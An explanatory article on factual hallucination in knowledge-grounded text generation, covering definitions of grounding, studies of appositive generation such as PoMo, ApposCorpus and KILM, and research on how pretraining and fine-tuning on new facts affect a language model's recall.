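# Factual hallucination in knowledge-grounded text generation: why models apply supplied facts inconsistently

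## What does it mean for a text to be grounded in a knowledge source?

In grounded text generation, a language model writes text whose facts should come from a given knowledge source, such as a database record, a document or a set of search results. The facts that the model receives from this source are called supplied facts. Companies use the technique because a model's training ends at some date and never covered their products or customers. The typical failure is hallucination, in which the model presents something as fact that is false or that the source does not support.

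An invented record about a hydrologist, Marta Lind, lists her employer as the University of Tartu, her birthplace as Lund, her birth year as 1974, and a prize she won in 2016. A model given this record writes "Marta Lind, a hydrologist at Uppsala University". The model got the form right, meaning the wording that adds a fact, since newspapers introduce scientists this way and the record does contain an employer to put there. But the value, the particular detail that fills the form, is wrong, and a reader who hasn't seen the record can't tell.

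The same thing can happen in several kinds of grounded generation. Some systems turn database records into prose, such as a table of basketball results into a match report. Others hold a conversation based on a document or a few database fields. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection and adds the results to the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes. Most people have met RAG through Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A model can also add background about a named person to an article on another subject, as with Lind. The model may get that fact from the prompt or from fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples.

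Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, collected examples from many of these tasks, and some look much like Lind's. One match report gives the Houston Rockets a record of 18-4, although the table lists 18 wins and 5 losses. Another text puts a hotel in a high price range when the database lists it as "moderate". They also found that tolerance for such errors is very low in summaries and text generated from data, but higher in open conversation, where a system also has to keep its user interested.

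Grounding requires more than correct values. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions. The answer must use all the knowledge in the supplied context that the question needs, and it must add nothing from elsewhere. In the paper's example, a personnel department asks a model about a candidate's résumé. One answer leaves out a key qualification and undersells the candidate. Another adds a detail from the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training and stores in its weights), which makes the candidate look better than the résumé does. Both answers would have passed earlier tests, which only checked whether the response contained the right answer or roughly matched the context. The first condition depends on what the question needs, so an article that names Lind's employer but omits her prize meets it unless somebody asked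 about prizes.

### Supported and true

A claim is a single checkable statement taken from a longer text (how to split a text into claims is a separate problem). The record supports, or entails, a claim when anyone who accepts the record must also accept the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same idea in an evaluation framework where human annotators judge whether sources support a model's statements.

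None of this settles whether the source is right. Suppose that the 1974 in Lind's record is a typing error for 1975, and that she took her doctorate in Oslo, which the record doesn't mention. The rest of the record is accurate. Then there are four possibilities:

| | The record supports the claim | The record does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Lind works at the University of Tartu | Lind took her doctorate in Oslo |
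| **False** | Lind's birth year is 1974 | Lind works at Uppsala University |

A model that writes "1974" produces grounded text but still misinforms the reader. Such supported falsehoods are easy to create. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article from 2026, describes how the podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post about a fake hot-dog-eating championship in which he placed first. A day later, Google ranked him top among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the victory. The article also describes a case like the Uppsala example, in which someone asked Google what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

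Unsupported truths get less attention, perhaps because nobody complains about them. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. One model's summary placed the election in 2016. The article never mentions the year, and the year is correct. (The same summary called him "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination. He was a Conservative.)

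Current systems often make true statements that their sources don't support. For *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) asked Google factual questions and collected 1,609 AI Overviews that the AI company Oumi could assess. In 39% the answer was correct and the cited sources supported every claim. In another 52% the answer was correct but at least one claim lacked support, and in 9% the answer was wrong. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, so some of the extra claims in the 52% group may be false. Webb could compare Google's older and newer models on 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. So a system can become more accurate and less grounded at the same time. The exact figures are uncertain because Webb had to assume that Google's model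 was given only the text fragments it cited. If it was given more, the unsupported share is too high.

Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported statement is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary and are correct given the document and background knowledge, much as a sports reporter adds context from knowing the game. But this seems risky given their own data, in which annotators reviewed summaries of 500 articles and judged more than 90% of the additions from outside the article to be wrong. The models that wrote those summaries were small by present standards, and newer ones contain far more factual knowledge.

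Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, take a strict view of grounding. They tested commercial RAG products, including one from their own company, on 18 questions whose answers were missing from the document collection. The right response to such questions is abstention, which means declining to state a fact because the source does not give it. A product built on Google's Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, despite an instruction to use only the documents and decline otherwise. Of those answers, 33 were correct. An ordinary accuracy score would count them as successes, but Do Rosario and colleagues count them all as grounding violations because the model answered from parametric knowledge. On a company's private files, which parametric knowledge does not cover, the same behaviour produces fabrications. Their reasoning seems right for private files but less persuasive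 for a news summary whose reader only wants the correct year.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers commonly divide unsupported claims into two kinds. Ji and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source can neither confirm nor refute. If the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and a summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the source doesn't mention China, the addition is extrinsic, though it may well be true.

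*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) puts this in symbols. R ⊨ c means that the reference R gives sufficient evidence for the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. A claim is intrinsic if R ⊨ ¬c, and extrinsic if neither holds. By this test Lind's doctorate in Oslo is extrinsic and "Uppsala University" is intrinsic. The second label assumes that Tartu is her sole employer, because some scientists hold two posts.

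The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" vary between papers. Maynez and colleagues, whose paper helped establish the terms, sort errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not in it. One summary in their paper calls the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", but the article names him Zac. The later definition would make this error intrinsic because it contradicts the article. Maynez and colleagues class it as extrinsic because "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article. They would class "Uppsala" as extrinsic for the same reason. Had the model written "a hydrologist at Lund University", the error would be intrinsic on either definition, because the model would have turned Lind's birthplace into a false employer.

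Authors also disagree about what the source is. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define an intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one as output inconsistent with the model's training data. They call truth about the world factuality and exclude it from the definition. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. If it answers "Tokyo", it is wrong but has not hallucinated. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers "Paris" when asked what the document says, it is right about the world but has hallucinated. This scheme is reasonable because a model can't be expected to report events after its training. However, outsiders can rarely inspect training data, and a detail that the input neither supports nor refutes fits part of both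 definitions. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) instead divides the field into factuality hallucination, measured against the world, and faithfulness hallucination, measured against the user's input. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) departs further from the earlier meanings, using "intrinsic" for a mismatch inside the model between what it has learned and the facts, and "extrinsic" for a lack of access to outside knowledge.

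Definitions also differ on whether unverifiable statements count as hallucinations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, count all of them to keep the standard clear, though they acknowledge that others object. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, mark each claim as true, false or unknown and treat only the false ones as hallucinations. In their opening example, a model has read "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply might be called a hallucination by someone who works on summarization, but not by someone who works on general question answering. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state its reference world, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources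 conflict. This would clarify a good deal, but under their definition an unsupported addition still counts as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination, unless the evaluator decides in advance that whatever the source omits is false.

The definition of grounding affects measurements of hallucination. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination. Most compared the text with the input, and seven papers used outside knowledge. In 11 papers, it was unclear what the evaluators had checked the text against, and five gave no definition.

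Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions as factually correct or not, then asked language models to do the same under two instructions. Under the first, the models were to count anything missing from a short reference answer as a hallucination. The second required a contradiction or a specific false claim. The two instructions lead to different labels when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. On 300 answers from one small model, GPT-5.4 under the first instruction flagged 144 answers that people had accepted and missed none that they had rejected. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the second instruction, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17, and agreement rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.71, apparently because it read the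 first instruction more leniently. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether "hallucinated" meant unsupported or false, and which source the evaluators used.

### How a language model writes a sentence

These definitions all concern the finished text, but explaining how "Tartu" turns into "Uppsala" requires a rough picture of how a model produces that text. Current language models mostly use a type of neural network called a Transformer, and they write by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the record and the words "Marta Lind, a hydrologist at", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model processes the record in the prompt as part of the preceding text.

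Inside the network, each token has a long list of numbers attached to it, the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some technical steps, one layer does this:

new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

Attention heads carry information to each token from earlier ones. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from those with high weights. A head that gives "Tartu" in the record a high weight copies that information into the stream where the employer's name should come. Feed-forward layers work on one token's stream at a time. They hold much of the model's parametric knowledge, such as an association between Swedish names, hydrology and Uppsala. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into a score for every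 possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

So attention can copy the right university from the prompt while the weights supply a wrong one, and both are added to the same sum. If the model learned the fact through fine-tuning, "Tartu" isn't in the prompt, so the weights have to supply it. In both cases, next-token prediction has no separate step that compares the chosen word with the record. The software also often picks the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If "Tartu" gets 75% and "Uppsala" 20%, the same prompt will produce Uppsala as Lind's university about one time in five.

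## Do models learn to add facts without learning the right ones?

An appositive is a phrase placed next to a name to tell the reader who the person is, such as "a hydrologist at Uppsala University" in "Marta Lind, a hydrologist at Uppsala University". Journalists use appositives often, so researchers have plenty of examples, and a few groups have studied models built only to generate them. Most of these models are tiny by present standards, and their scores are outdated. The experiments are still useful because they separate the wording of a phrase from its facts, which is harder to do with longer texts.

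### Choosing a fact and wording it

For *PoMo*, Kang, Logan and colleagues (2019) took 231,057 sentences from the New York Times, CNN and the Daily Mail and removed the phrase after a person's name. A model had to write the missing phrase using the rest of the sentence, the sentence before it and everything listed about the person in Wikidata, a free public database. For example, in a sentence about anti-war groups, the journalist had introduced Noam Chomsky as "the Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor and antiwar activist", which gives his job and the part of his life relevant to the story.

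So the model has to pick facts before it can word them. Kang and colleagues tested the picking separately, with a network that chose two facts for each sentence. They scored it with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the chosen facts that the journalist had used) and recall R (the share of the journalist's facts that the network chose):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a scale from 0 to 100, the network scored 64.5 overall. It scored 77 for employers and 50 for occupations, but only 16 for citizenship and 7 for birthplaces. Kang and colleagues think broad facts, which many people share, are easier to choose than narrow ones, with employers as the exception. These scores measure which facts the network chose, not whether their values were correct. If a journalist had mentioned Lind's birthplace and the network chose her employer, it would lose points even though she does work in Tartu.

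To find out how much the choice of facts mattered, Kang and colleagues gave the writing model only the facts that the journalist had used. They scored the phrases by word overlap, using the same F1 formula but ignoring words like "the" and "of". The score rose from 41.4 to 56.2. Giving the model the ten facts that the network ranked highest didn't help (40.3), and with no facts the score fell to 10.3. Readers preferred the original phrase to the generated one by 46% to 43.2% when the model had the journalist's facts, and by 57.6% to 20% when the facts were chosen automatically.

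Neither measure tests whether a phrase is true. Suppose the journalist wrote "a hydrologist at the University of Tartu" and the model writes "a hydrologist at Uppsala University". Two of the three content words match, so the model's phrase scores a word F1 of 67 despite naming the wrong employer, while a true phrase, "a prize-winning scientist", scores 0. The readers compared two phrases in a sentence, and could easily have preferred a fluent one with a false employer.

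One of the published errors does involve a value. In a story about a party leadership contest, the journalist called the British politician Kenneth Clarke "a former chancellor of the exchequer". Given all the facts, the model wrote "the Home Secretary". Given only the relevant fact, it wrote "the Chancellor of the Exchequer". Both phrases have the right form, but they wrongly present Clarke as still in office. He had held both offices and the record listed both, but the model had no information about when he left them.

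### Deciding whether to add anything

Writers don't need to describe a person who is famous or whom the article has already introduced. In *The ApposCorpus*, Kementchedjhieva, Lu and Tetreault (2020) therefore had models first predict whether a name needed a descriptive phrase, then write one if it did. They trained the models on Wikipedia and tested them on news that human annotators had checked. On English news about people, one model correctly predicted whether a phrase was needed 72% of the time, but the phrases it wrote had a word F1 of only 6 out of 100.

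These two numbers aren't comparable, so the difference between them doesn't show how much better the models learned when to add a fact than which fact to add. About half of the test sentences needed a phrase, so a program that always adds one would get about 50%, and 72% is a modest improvement on that. Word overlap has no such baseline. It also drops whenever the model chooses a different true fact, and these models had to move from Wikipedia's style to that of newspapers.

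The same model decided correctly on 95% of the sentences whose phrases matched a Wikidata fact. But every one of those sentences needed a phrase, so the program that always adds one would have scored 100%.

Readers' judgments were more favourable than the word counts. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested a related model that could copy words directly from its input. When the phrase described a person, readers preferred the model's choice 47.3% of the time and the original writer's 46.3%. For organisations, they preferred the original by 66% to 26.5%. Again, they judged each sentence out of context, and they strongly preferred having some phrase to having none. They rejected a phrase that called Frank Bainimarama "the President of Fiji" in a sentence that later referred to someone else as the country's president, and another that introduced Qatar as "Qatar".

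### Were the facts in the record?

Many of these bad phrases may instead occur because the right fact wasn't in the record. In the English news test, only 29.3% of the reference phrases about people and 35.4% of those about organisations shared at least one content word with any Wikidata fact about their subject. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues also checked 100 unmatched phrases from English Wikipedia by hand. Most gave ordinary details, such as a person's occupation, position or country of origin, which Wikidata usually contains but lacked for that person or organisation.

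A missing fact explains why the model couldn't write the right phrase, but not why it wrote a specific one anyway. Its training is a likely reason. In the English Wikipedia data, only about a quarter of the phrases about people matched a Wikidata fact. Most of the rest contained details that weren't in the input, so the model could improve its score on them only by guessing.

A result from Kementchedjhieva and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared two versions of the same model on test sentences whose facts were available. The version trained only on phrases with a matching fact reached a word F1 of 19.6, and the version trained on everything reached 10.8. So training on examples with missing facts may make a model worse at using facts that are present. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the larger training set also included sentences that needed no phrase. Kementchedjhieva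 and colleagues attribute the drop to a harder learning task in general.

Missing facts are less of a problem in Kang and colleagues' data, because they kept a phrase only if the person's Wikidata facts covered at least 30% of its content words. A phrase could still include details with no source, but both of Clarke's offices were among the supplied facts, and the model picked the less relevant one.

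### Descriptions trained into the weights

In *KILM*, Xu, Namazifar and colleagues (2023) trained facts into the weights of BART, an older language model that learns by repairing damaged text. In Wikipedia articles, they inserted Wikipedia's short description of a person or thing after its linked name, with special markers at the start and end. "Joker", for example, was followed by "fictional character throughout the DC Universe". They then blanked out the description and trained the model to restore it, alongside BART's usual text-repair training.

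For the test, they took sentences from ApposCorpus and placed an empty description slot after the name. Whatever the model wrote in the slot counted as its phrase. Judges compared the phrases from the original BART and the retrained model, which shares the name KILM with the method, and looked up the facts online:

| Test sentences | Proper appositive: BART | Proper appositive: KILM | Not hallucinated: BART | Not hallucinated: KILM |
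|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, news | 48.0 | 94.0 | 28.3 | 42.0 |
| Organisations, news | 26.0 | 97.0 | 41.7 | 56.8 |
| People, Wikipedia | 30.8 | 89.9 | 32.7 | 50.3 |
| Organisations, Wikipedia | 48.5 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 61.0 |

These figures are winning rates. Judges could choose either phrase in a pair, both or neither, and a choice of "both" counted as a win for each model. A judge might pick the better of two flawed phrases, or pass over an acceptable phrase because the other was better, so the 42.0 for people in the news doesn't mean that 58% of KILM's phrases were false.

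The figures show roughly how often judges rejected both phrases as hallucinated. If judges had always accepted at least one, the two "not hallucinated" rates in each row would add up to 100 or more. For people in the news they add up to 70.3, so judges must have rejected both at least 29.7% of the time. Training raised the scores for a proper appositive by 46 to 71 points, but the scores for avoiding hallucination by only 11 to 18, with only 50 sentences in each group. The large gain in form is unsurprising, because KILM was trained to fill exactly this kind of slot. But the training examples also contained the facts that fill it, and factual accuracy improved much less.

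The published examples show the same pattern. KILM described the Burma Socialist Programme Party as "founded in 1948 by Ne Win", which reads like an encyclopedia entry, but the party was founded in 1962. It also called Sultana Kamal a "Bangladesh politician", while the original writer called her "a human rights activist".

Missing facts could again be part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's short descriptions of people mostly give nationality and occupation. The actors Columbus Short and Drew Fuller are both described only as "American actor", which is little help if a news story needs to mention a marriage or a prize. Another of their tests avoids this problem by asking the model to reproduce descriptions that were in its training data. The smaller version gave the exact description 38% of the time and the larger one 43%. These scores may understate what the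 model learned, because "US actor" would count as wrong where the description has "American actor".

### Learning from people who add things

Xu and colleagues also trained BART on conversations from the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, this time without any source text. In one reply, the model called *The Simpsons* a great show and then said that Homer Simpson and Matt Groening created it. An opinion followed by a partly false claim is fairly typical of models trained on this dataset.

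In the original conversations, one person chats about a topic while looking at a short passage from Wikipedia. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists compare 200 of these human replies with the passages, and 62% were at least partly unsupported. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on the conversations and gave it the passages as well. GPT-2's replies were at least partly unsupported 81% of the time. The share with no support at all rose more, from 20% for people to 66% for GPT-2.

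Dziri and colleagues counted everything unsupported as hallucination, including true statements and opinions, so the 62% is not a rate of false statements. A passage about skiing can't show that the speaker loves skiing, for example, but people share opinions in any normal conversation. About half of the unsupported human replies were mainly opinions, feelings or personal experiences. That leaves perhaps 30% of all replies with some other unsupported content, and some of that was true or was a question. The figure also depends on who labels the replies, since crowd workers who judged 4,000 replies arrived at 74%.

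GPT-2 mostly added opinions and experiences too, so the study provides little evidence about wrong names and dates, but better evidence that a model learns to go beyond its source. The people who wrote the training replies often ignored the passage, and the model trained on those replies ignored it more. Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the random choice of words during generation, but left testing them for later work.

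They also tested CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with control codes that steer it towards objective, supported replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it cut hallucination to 36%. However, 42% of its replies were "uncooperative", meaning the passage supported them but they didn't fit the conversation. Most of these copied large parts of the passage, sometimes all of it. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both supported and suitable, compared with 24.1% of human replies. So CTRL avoided unsupported facts largely by producing replies that didn't fit the conversation. On two other conversation datasets, it hallucinated about as often as people did.

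### Added background in newer systems

Current systems add background even when nobody has given them that task. Translation is a good example because human translators add background deliberately. *PETra* (2025), a collection of 3,000 annotated sentence pairs, describes a translator who writes "Angela Merkel, former German Chancellor" for readers who may not know the name.

Language models now do this as well, with mixed results. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) looked at translations produced in their work for the translation company Language Weaver. Some additions were ones a good translator would make, such as expanding "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers. But one Dutch translation turned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into North Korea's programme, although the source sentence named no country. The addition reads well and may have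 been true in context, but it could also be a serious political mistake.

Vasileva and Sim found unsupported additions in 22 of 197 English sentences that language models had translated into Italian in 2023. All 197 were sentences on which translators had left comments, so 11% may not be the general rate. A program that looked for Italian words with no counterpart in the English caught 17 of the 22, but it also flagged 59 other sentences. Three of those 59 contained a helpful explanation, and most of the rest reflected differences between the languages or mistakes by the program. Helpful background therefore seems to have been rarer than invented detail in this sample. Vasileva and Sim took most of their good examples from translations made in 2025, but they give no counts for these. Newer models may be better at adding helpful background.

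Simplifying scientific text can also lead models to add incorrect facts, because lay readers need definitions that the original leaves out. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) gives an example in which the simplified version of a sentence about autonomous vehicles adds "which are vehicles that can fly". A definition belongs there, but this one is wrong. Because the source text can't confirm a definition it doesn't contain, *PlainQAFact* (2025) checks explanations added to medical summaries against outside sources. According to *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026), a research competition held in September 2026 had a separate task on what language models add when they simplify scientific text.

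Removing the additions has a drawback here too, as it did for CTRL. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) had a language model revise simplified texts so that they stuck to the source. The revised texts stayed closer to the original wording, but in one case the SARI score for simplification fell from 43 to 33. SARI compares a system's additions, deletions and unchanged words with those of human writers, so some of the drop may come from removing additions that readers would have found useful.

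The errors look much worse when a model has to supply a whole profile from memory. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model filled in database-style records for 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. For citizenship, 40% of its values matched neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, a similar database. For the philosophers' influences, 90% matched neither. The model could evidently fill in the fields, but it is unclear how many of its values were false. Lists of influences are never complete, and the paper acknowledges that, as in ApposCorpus, an unmatched value may be correct but missing from the databases.

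A fairer way to test the value alone is to give the model every fact it needs and have it state them. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The facts concerned Czech and Slovak people, places and events. Some were true, some had their details swapped, and some involved invented names. The facts with invented names are especially informative because no model can have learned them in training, so a correct value has to come from the supplied facts.

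The large models followed both true and invented facts closely. Another language model, Kimi K3, rated each text's faithfulness to the facts from 1 to 5, and the large models averaged 4.94 for true facts and 4.92 for invented ones. They added or substituted a wrong name, place or other entity in fewer than 1% of texts, compared with 2% to 5% for the smallest models. The smallest models' overall ratings were much lower, mainly because they could hardly write Upper Sorbian, one of the four languages in the test, but they still averaged 4.70 in English. Kimi K3's ratings were 0.16 to 0.35 points higher than those of human judges on a sample, which is too small a difference to change these findings.

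This strongly supports the rival explanation. When a current large model has the fact in its prompt and a clear instruction to state it, the value is nearly always right. The claim that models learn the form without the value fairly described KILM, and it still seems fair when a model must take the detail from memory, but it is wrong as a general description of how current models handle supplied facts. There are exceptions, such as when Llama 4 Scout, a mid-sized model in the test, dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, as history books do, although the altered record said 2013.

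However, Kochelka and colleagues set an easier task than the one in PoMo. Their models had to state all of the one to nine facts they received, and never had to decide which ones suited an article or whether to add anything. Faithfulness also tended to fall as the number of facts grew. Longer records are harder still. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which small open models wrote weather forecasts, hockey reports and product descriptions from raw data, and 76% to 86% of the texts contained at least one error. Those models are two generations old and the measure is strict, but a weather forecast in that test came from a record of over 3,000 tokens, and the main difficulty was finding the right number.

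## Why does training teach the form of a factual statement before its content?

KILM's training examples contained the facts its descriptions needed, yet its wording improved much more than its accuracy. Part of the explanation lies in how a language model learns from text. For each token in a training text, the model pays a penalty, called the loss, which depends on the probability p it had given that token:

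loss = −ln p

A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and an unlikely token costs a lot. Training adjusts the weights to bring the average loss down.

Suppose the training texts are biographies of 10,000 scientists who work for 100 equally common employers, and treat each employer's name as one token. Every biography contains the words "works at the University of", so the model soon predicts them at almost no cost. At the next word, a model that has learned which employers exist, but not who works where, can only give each a probability of 1/100. It pays

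−ln(1/100) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats

for every scientist (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Only texts about Marta Lind can lower the cost of her employer. If the model learned to give "Tartu" a probability of 90% after her name, that cost would drop to about 0.1.

So nearly all the remaining loss is at the value, and training changes the model to reduce it, but in a different direction for each person. Lind's biography makes "Tartu" more likely after "works at the University of", the next biography makes "Bergen" more likely, and these changes largely cancel out until the model connects employers to names. Meanwhile, training reinforces the same wording 10,000 times. At this stage the model writes well-formed sentences in which the employer is wrong 99 times out of 100.

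### Learning facts about invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues observed this order directly in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They trained a small Transformer on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then tested it on sentence patterns it had not seen used for that person, so repeating a memorised sentence wouldn't help. They compared its loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss possible using only how common each value is, without information about any individual. In the employer example, this baseline is 4.6 nats.

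The model's loss reached the baseline very early and stayed there, with almost every value wrong, for a period that grew nearly in proportion to the number of people. The model started to learn who had which attributes only after this plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases when they changed the model's size or learning rate, and even when they replaced attention with a different mechanism.

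The plateau appears to be the time the model needs to build its recall circuits. To recall Lind's employer from its weights, the model first has to combine the parts of her name so that the feed-forward layers can retrieve the facts associated with it. An attention layer then has to carry the employer to the position where the model should state it. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at several points in training and imposed them on new models trained from scratch. The new models had no plateau when given patterns from after the first model's plateau.

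Learning the form of a factual statement first seems to delay learning the value. Attention patterns from very early in training were worse for learning the value than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attends mainly to the words that show what kind of attribute comes next, and very little to the name. It can then produce a plausible employer, but the right one is harder to learn because errors at the value hardly affect how the model processes the name.

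The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model learned about the rarer people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training on a small group of people first and adding everyone else later.

As soon as the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. It was less confident about them than about familiar people, so its confidence partly reflected whether it had seen a person in training. But an ideal model would give the baseline probabilities for unfamiliar people, and this model stopped doing so.

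Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies, known as replay, helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable, and a tiny network without attention showed the same collapse, so they think the new facts corrupt what the feed-forward layers store. Their model had only 44 million parameters and was trained only on biographies, so they can only speculate that a large model trained on ordinary text goes through similar plateaus.

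### What new facts do to old ones

Most later work on fine-tuning builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each factual question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the test answers, so any drop in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

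The model learned to answer the known questions quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula fits the results well:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. The worst case was a training set of only unknown facts. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from fine-tuning. For example, training on where places are could cause wrong answers about who founded a company.

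Gekhman and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With a training set of half known and half unknown facts, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it got about 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong. A model given ordinary fine-tuning and stopped early answered every question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. Which result is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

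Fine-tuning on new facts does more harm when all the facts of one kind are new. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people and taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university. When all the questions about one attribute concerned people the model had not learned about, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had. Even a few such questions greatly reduced accuracy if they were the only ones about that attribute, but they did less harm when mixed with questions about people the model had learned about. This is a problem for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own products, since every fact of that kind may be new to the model.

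Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, saves some known facts for the end of training. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% worked better than mixing the same facts in throughout. But KnownPatch mainly protects old facts. In the main experiments, they trained the model for three passes through the data, but they used 20 when they wanted it to acquire most of the new facts.

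Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated learning the form of an answer from learning new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other known facts held out of training. The models needed only one or two passes to learn the question format. In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training set had no new facts.

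Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the training while freezing parts of the network:

| What fine-tuning could change | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, but no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers therefore works well when the model needs to learn a format but no new facts. For models that need both, they used self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model after it had learned the format, then added a penalty whenever further training moved the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. The drop on held-out facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

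The problem was milder with realistic data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. The drop from the peak was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training.

### Why would learning one fact damage another?

Gekhman and colleagues suspect that training on unknown facts teaches a habit: the model learns to produce answers that its knowledge doesn't support. The conversation data that Dziri and colleagues audited could teach the same habit, since most of the human replies went beyond the passage. Kaplan and colleagues think the main cause is interference between similar names. In their account, a name has an internal representation k, a list of numbers that the network uses to look up stored facts. When the model learns an answer for a new name, the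 scores of possible answers for an old name change too:

change in an answer's score for the old name = learning rate × answer term × (k_new · k_old)

The answer term is positive for the answer being learned, and k_new · k_old measures how much the two representations overlap. If fine-tuning teaches the model that Marta Lindgren works at Uppsala University, "Uppsala" also becomes more likely for Marta Lind, because the representations of the two names overlap.

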